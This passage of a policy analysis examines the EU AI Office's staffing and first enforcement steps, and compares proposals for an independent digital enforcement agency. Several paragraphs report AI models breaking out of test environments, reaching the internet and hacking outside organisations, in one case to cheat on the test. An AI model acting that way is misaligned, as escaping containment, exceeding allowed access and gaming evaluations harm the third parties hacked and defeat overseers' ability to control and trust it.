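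The 36 are existing staff in one unit, while the 38 are additions to the Office. The "evaluation unit" is probably the safety unit, and the gap between 36 and "over 40" may come from different counting dates or from leaving out support staff. If all 38 newcomers joined and nobody left, the Office would have around 180 people. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* gives a figure of 53 extra staff for centralised enforcement and for a "sandbox" where companies can try out AI systems under supervision. The 38 may be part of those 53.

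The Office has grown steadily but more slowly than planned. Plans from autumn 2025 implied about 160 staff by the end of that year, but the following June Virkkunen reported only "more than 140". Axel Voss, one of the three MEPs who had asked about the director, had argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 people. By summer 2026 the whole Office still had fewer than 200 staff, and less than a third of them worked in the safety unit.

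### Using the new powers

Before August 2026, the Office worked with model developers mainly through a voluntary code of practice, which explains how they can meet their legal duties. The Commission appointed thirteen experts to work on it in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment. The code missed its deadline of 2 May 2025, and an official blamed the delay on requests for more time to consult. Transformer reported that 27 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had signed the code by mid-September 2025.

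The first serious incidents came just before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had broken out of a test environment. They used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test. On 31 July Anthropic said that its models had hacked three organisations during testing.

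Brando Benifei, Tudorache's fellow rapporteur, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI hack from a company blog post and called for a more active Office, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. His complaint is about incident reporting as well as how active the Office is. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but in July the Commission could not yet penalise a company for failing to do so. An agency set up under the same timetable would also have lacked that power.

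The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August, three weeks after receiving them. It sent developers a "Simple request for information", with additional questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Mätzler had found the Office "very cooperative" before August and saw the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to be ready. Virkkunen did not name the recipients but said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

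OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the hacks, but the Office found these insufficient and then sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026).

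On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The record is modest, but it covers only four months. The Commission had to find out what had happened inside two private companies, including whether the hacks had affected anyone in the EU. An independent agency would have needed the same information, so the delay is weak evidence of political reluctance.

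### Does the Act cover testing?

The Commission's larger problem may be the law itself, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before it reaches the market. Lawyers have argued that this puts the incidents beyond the Act, since both happened during tests. Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports the EU's official position that the Act is strong enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks, under threat of heavy fines or even bans. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) found legal experts less certain. By then Google had disclosed a similar case in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

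The Act's wording supports arguments on both sides. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, which does not fit an accidental escape well. Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks arising from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Article 2(8) exclusion would also be harder to invoke for a model that was already on sale when the test took place, as OpenAI's flagship may have been.

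Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before their release. If the lawyers' broad reading of the exclusion is right, that power would be much narrower than it sounds. The Court of Justice would make the final decision, and an agency would have had to apply the same two articles and defend its reading there too.

Independence could matter more in deciding whether to open a case. If the investigations are delayed until January or never begin, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether officials doubted their legal case or commissioners wanted to avoid a dispute with the US government, which has objected to EU fines on American technology companies. The second explanation would be less likely if the director were barred from taking instructions from the Commission.

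## Proposals to give enforcement to an independent agency

Critics of the Commission's role want to move enforcement to an agency whose decisions no commissioner could delay or overrule. Their argument has four steps:

1. The Commission negotiates trade agreements and pursues industrial policy as well as enforcing digital law.
2. Those aims can make its enforcement too weak or too harsh.
3. An agency protected from political instructions would enforce more accurately.
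4. Such an agency would be lawful and workable.

Nobody disputes that the Commission has these roles, but the other steps need evidence. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority*, a March 2026 policy brief from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, is the fullest attempt to weigh that evidence. It covers the AI Act and two other laws that the Commission enforces: the Digital Services Act (DSA), on online content, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), on competition in markets that the largest technology companies dominate.

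### Pressure on the Commission

The Commission has changed its plans under American pressure before. In 2021 it suspended work on an EU digital tax. In 2024 it dropped rules meant to protect European cloud data from foreign courts, after the United States threatened to shut European companies out of government contracts. Both cases, though, were about making new rules, and the Commission's record on enforcing existing ones is more mixed.

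In September 2025 the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, reportedly paused a fine on Google for fear of US retaliation. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine later that week, according to Dawn's *EU hits Google with 2.95bn euro fine despite Trump threats*. The trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had reportedly lobbied that year to delay a Google sanction and protect a fragile trade truce, Bertuzzi writes in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*. In December the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named the French AI developer Mistral among them, according to TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers*.

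A second Google case followed a similar course. In *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, Zenner and Koomen (2026), who want a new enforcement agency, write that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen personally directed the delay of a fine that officials had already prepared. They rely on reports that had drawn protests from more than thirty civil society organisations. Twenty-five American lawmakers urged President Trump on 21 July 2026 to open trade investigations into the EU's digital rules (Foo, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*, 2026). Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. According to AFP's *EU fines Google 890 million Euros* (2026), this was the largest total for one company under that law, but an official put it at 0.22% of Google's turnover, compared with a maximum of 10%.

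The next day Trump announced an investigation of EU trade practices and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). In November the United States proposed tariffs on the EU and 13 other economies, but the US Trade Representative's office gave excess manufacturing capacity as the reason (USTR, 2026), so the proposal is poor evidence of retaliation for the fine.

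These cases suggest that American threats can delay a decision but do not show that threats can stop one. Delay matters because a company can continue the disputed conduct in the meantime. None of the cases concerned the AI Act. However, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Office, also oversees the DSA and shares responsibility for the DMA, so she would face the same trade-offs in a case against OpenAI or Anthropic.

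Pressure could also make the Commission too harsh on foreign companies if it came to see fines as a way to reduce Europe's dependence on American technology. Bruegel found that the phrase "protect European" appeared in Commission publications on digital policy and related areas about four times a year from 2000 to 2019, and 48 times a year from 2020 to 2025. This is weak evidence because it measures how the Commission talks about policy rather than how it decides cases.

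Bruegel acknowledged in March that there was "as yet no evidence" that the Commission had incorrectly enforced any of the three laws. The Commission had taken few decisions under the DSA and DMA, and could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on models. The brief adds that wrongful inaction is hard to prove, because outsiders rarely know what case the Commission could have brought. For the same reason, nobody can measure how much of a problem an agency would solve.

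### Does independence improve enforcement?

The best evidence on the effects of independence comes from national competition authorities. Koop and Hanretty (2018), whose study Bruegel cites, compared authorities in 30 OECD countries and found that those with more formal independence ranked higher for the perceived quality of their work, as did larger ones. The study measured reputation, which may differ from the accuracy of decisions. Countries that grant their regulators independence may also have better courts and administration, which could explain the higher rankings.

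Two other studies in the brief, by Ma (2010) and Guidi (2015), found that independence had no effect when it existed only on paper and the government kept political control. A wider survey of utility and financial services regulators found that independence had either a benefit or no significant effect. An AI agency would therefore need secure terms for its leaders and a protected budget as well as a clause forbidding instructions, since a government can influence a regulator through its leaders' tenure or its funding.

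Bruegel also cites American research on lobbying, including a study in which regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied them. The brief uses this as evidence that political influence distorts enforcement. But several American bank regulators are formally independent agencies, so the finding equally suggests that independence does not always prevent such influence.

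### A trade threat in numbers

Bruegel uses a simple game to explain why an independent agency might withstand a trade threat better than the Commission. The EU chooses whether to enforce its rules against an American company, and the United States chooses whether to impose tariffs. The brief uses only algebraic symbols, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose enforcement is worth 3 to the EU and −2 to the United States, while a trade war is worth −5 to the EU and −4 to the United States.

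| | US imposes tariffs | US imposes no tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| **EU enforces** | EU −2, US −6 | EU 3, US −2 |
| **EU does not enforce** | EU −5, US −4 | EU 0, US 0 |

Without threats, the EU enforces, because enforcing raises its payoff by 3 whatever the United States does. The United States imposes no tariffs, because they would lower its payoff by 4 whatever the EU does. The EU therefore ends up with a payoff of 3 and the United States with −2.

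Now suppose the United States convincingly promises tariffs if, and only if, the EU enforces. The EU can no longer get 3. Enforcing gives it −2, and backing down gives it 0. A political enforcer that cares about the whole European economy backs down, so the United States also gets 0 instead of −2 and doesn't have to impose the tariffs.

An insulated agency does not weigh tariffs when it decides a case, and the Commission cannot stop it. Since enforcement will go ahead either way, the United States gets a payoff of −6 if it imposes tariffs and −2 if it does not. If it cares about its own losses, it drops the threat, and the EU's payoff is 3 again.

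The result depends on whether the United States is willing to hurt itself by retaliating. The threat worked on the Commission only because it seemed willing. If it is, an agency leaves the EU with −2, which is worse than backing down. Bruegel expects the United States to give up eventually because retaliation would gain it nothing. If the same payoffs recurred every year, two years of trade war would leave the EU with −4, and it would need two years of undisturbed enforcement, worth 6, to come out ahead. But in 2025 the United States imposed tariffs on vehicles from Canada and Mexico that the brief itself describes as self-defeating.

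The game also assumes that enforcement is always right and that the agency always enforces, but a real agency must be free to drop a weak case. It also could not stop the United States from pressing the EU to change the law or cut the agency's budget. In January 2026 the US State Department threatened Britain over an investigation of the social network X by Ofcom, a regulator whose cases British ministers do not control. Bruegel considers such threats empty, but Ofcom's independence did not prevent this one. An independent agency would probably be better at protecting individual cases from such pressure than at protecting the rules.

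### What EU law allows

The main legal obstacle is the Meroni doctrine. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, let outside bodies run a scheme of levies and subsidies for scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the sums it had to pay. In 1958 the Court of Justice ruled that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers, but not wide discretion that amounts to making policy.

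The Court relaxed this rule in 2014, when it rejected Britain's challenge to the emergency power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to ban short selling, or betting that a price will fall. An agency may now exercise some discretion if the law sets objective criteria and specific conditions and the courts can review its decisions. The doctrine still has some force. Zenner and Koomen cite a legal commentary that saw its "revival" in a June 2024 judgment on the EU's system for dealing with failing banks.

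An agency could lawfully do much of the AI Office's work on systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model may pose such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. An agency could check how much computation a developer used, whether it tested the model, and whether it handed over the documents the law requires.

Deciding whether a developer has reduced a risk enough is harder. Suppose a model can help a novice carry out a cyberattack, and its developer's filters block most but not all harmful requests. Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a political judgement, because it depends partly on how much people benefit from the model. An agency could apply a limit set by the Commission, such as a maximum success rate in a specified test. Without one, the developer could argue in court that the agency was making policy.

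Bruegel sees less legal risk in an agency to enforce the AI Act than in one to enforce the DMA, because the AI Act resembles product-safety law and leaves its enforcer little discretion. Bruegel concedes in a footnote that the duty to reduce systemic risk may involve some discretion. This is important because that duty is the most likely basis for a case against OpenAI or Anthropic over their models' escapes.

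EU lawmakers have delegated direct enforcement powers to ESMA and the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA). ESMA supervises credit rating agencies and trade repositories, which keep records of derivatives trades. AMLA, established in 2024, will supervise 40 complex cross-border financial groups. Both agencies can investigate companies directly and fine them, and only the EU courts can overturn their decisions. They collect fees from the companies they supervise, and their leaders can lose their posts only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job.

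ESMA and AMLA differ in who decides a case. ESMA's Board of Supervisors consists of the heads of the national regulators, much like the management board in Parliament's 2023 plan for an AI Office. At AMLA, a chair and five independent full-time members decide on breaches and fines, which should leave less room for national bargaining. AMLA is the closer model for an AI agency, but it is largely untested, and Bruegel expects it to become fully operational only around mid-2028.

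### Three proposals

Bruegel wants an agency for the DSA but not, for now, for the AI Act. Zenner and Koomen want one agency for several digital laws, including the rules on general-purpose models. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, wants the same. Zenner and Koomen point out that CERRE's members include several of the companies that such an agency would regulate.

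| | Bruegel | Zenner and Koomen | CERRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency for AI models? | Not yet | Yes, during the 2028–2034 EU budget | Potentially |
| Other laws covered | DSA | DSA, DMA and some cross-border data cases | DSA and DMA |
| How to build it | Move the Commission's DSA staff into a new agency | Convert an existing agency and move Commission staff into it | Create an EU regulator linked to consolidated national ones |

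#### Bruegel's reasons for waiting

Bruegel argues that the DSA attracts the most political pressure, because of its links to free speech, and that its main obligations are unlikely to change soon. The AI Act, however, is still changing. Lawmakers added its rules for general-purpose models late, and the Commission proposed amendments before the Act was fully in force. Bruegel argues that moving the AI Office's experts to an agency would make the Commission's future AI proposals worse.

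The amendments adopted in June 2026, which gave the AI Office new powers and postponed major duties, support this argument. But Bruegel gives no test for when the law will be stable enough, and AI may keep changing faster than lawmakers can follow. The brief's argument also applies mainly to staff who do both jobs. The Commission could keep a policy team and require the agency to advise it.

#### An agency built from HaDEA

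Zenner and Koomen propose converting the European Health and Digital Executive Agency (HaDEA), which manages EU spending programmes, into a Digital Enforcement Agency. The new agency could investigate, inspect and fine developers of general-purpose models. An executive board modelled on AMLA's would make its decisions, and the Commission's representative would have no vote. Zenner writes in a personal capacity, but he heads the office of Axel Voss, the MEP who had questioned how the Commission would choose the AI Office's director.

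HaDEA could not enforce the EU's digital laws in its present form. The Commission creates executive agencies like HaDEA to run EU programmes and supervises their work, so they are not independent of it. Zenner and Koomen acknowledge in a footnote that such agencies cannot enforce the law against private parties. Their plan therefore needs a founding act to turn HaDEA into a different kind of agency, and amendments to each digital law to transfer the Commission's powers.

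One of the plan's main selling points, in the words of the paper's summary, is "No new EU agency, no standalone legislative proposal", but the founding act would in substance create a new agency. The plan would save the work of setting up offices, accounts and personnel systems, but it would not supply investigators, since HaDEA's staff manage programmes.

The Commission would still decide which models fall under the stricter rules for systemic risk. This makes the proposal easier to reconcile with the Meroni doctrine, because a political body would keep a policy decision. But the Commission could still be pressured to protect a company by not designating its model. This would be difficult for the largest models, which exceed the computing threshold, and easier for smaller models whose risks depend on something other than size.

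Zenner and Koomen want to include the agency in the negotiations on the 2028–2034 budget, because the next opportunity would come seven years later. In reply to Bruegel, they add that the relevant parts of the AI Act will have applied for two years by 2028. The timing makes political sense, but the EU would have to design the agency before the Commission has established, in its 2028 and 2029 reviews, whether one is needed.

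#### CERRE's digital agency

CERRE has proposed a European Digital Agency that could take over the Commission's enforcement of the DSA, the DMA and the rules on general-purpose models. The proposal is modelled on EU banking supervision, in which the European Central Bank supervises the largest banks directly and national authorities supervise most of the others. According to Zenner and Koomen, this would not necessarily require changing the EU treaties.

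Large companies may simply prefer one predictable regulator to many, and Zenner and Koomen hope that this will soften the industry's resistance to their own plan. But the companies also have an interest in how strict that regulator would be. CERRE's corporate membership is therefore a reason to look closely at the proposed regulator's powers and at who would appoint its leaders, though it does not make the proposal wrong. The three proposals are also somewhat connected, since Zenner and Koomen thank Mario Mariniello, who wrote Bruegel's brief, and Zach Meyers, a co-author of CERRE's paper, for helpful discussions.

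### Costs and objections

Officials who defend the present arrangement say that it helps to keep policy and enforcement together, because enforcers learn where a law is unclear and can tell the colleagues who draft amendments. Zenner and Koomen answer that keeping them together has not produced coordination, and that the AI Office and the teams enforcing the DSA and DMA have struggled to work together on deepfakes. If so, moving them all to one agency might help, but so might better management within the Commission.

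Staffing is a more immediate difficulty. Zenner and Koomen estimate that their agency would need 450 to 500 staff, about 140 of them for general-purpose models and data processing. They expect roughly 350 to come from the Commission's enforcement units, but that figure includes planned posts, so some of these people may not have been hired yet. They also report that the Commission has a 76% shortfall in staff for the DMA alone.

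Fees could cover part of the agency's budget. Very large platforms already pay the Commission up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income for supervision under the DSA. The AI Act has no such fee for model developers, so lawmakers would have to add one. A fee fixed by law would also make it harder for the Commission or national governments to punish the agency by cutting its funding.

National governments have resisted similar plans. Ireland has guarded its role as host to most of the American platforms, and Germany has defended the powers of its federal and state authorities. Bertuzzi says member states have also been unwilling to fund a costly new body. This resistance may be easing. Ministers from 13 countries discussed a single EU digital regulator in autumn 2025, according to Bruegel.

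Appointments can undermine a regulator's independence even when the law protects it. In 2025 Ireland chose a former Meta lobbyist as a data protection commissioner, a post that EU law requires to be independent. Zenner and Koomen would bar serving politicians and senior Commission officials from chairing the agency they propose, and would require at least six years in a related national leadership position. These conditions would prevent an internal promotion like Lucilla Sioli's at the AI Office, but would also exclude most scientists.

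Independence also makes a regulator harder to hold to account. Parliament can force the whole Commission to resign, but it would have no such power over an agency whose leaders can be removed only for misconduct. Courts can correct unlawful decisions, but not a poor choice of priorities. Zenner and Koomen propose parliamentary hearings, a board of appeal and an oversight board, and admit that these would not fully resolve the problem. The objection is serious if the agency decides how much risk from AI the public should accept, but weaker if elected lawmakers set that standard and the agency only applies it.

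### Independence from AI companies

An agency independent of the Commission could still depend on the companies it regulates. If only a developer has the computers, staff and access needed to test its model, the agency would have to rely on the developer's results, as the AI Office would.

On 16 November 2026, the Commission's own scientific and ethics advisers addressed this dependence in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They urged Europe to expand its capacity to evaluate and govern AI systems "independently of the companies and ...". They called for more scientific and technical expertise, better evaluation facilities and less strategic dependence. The EU could do all of this while the AI Office remained part of the Commission.

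Outside experts can be another source of dependence. Regulators without enough technical staff often need them, and some of these experts have undisclosed ties to the companies under investigation. Zenner and Koomen would require their agency's advisers to list current and past commercial relationships on a register, and to wait before advising on a matter that involves a former client. The Commission could apply the same rules to the AI Office's advisers without waiting for an agency.
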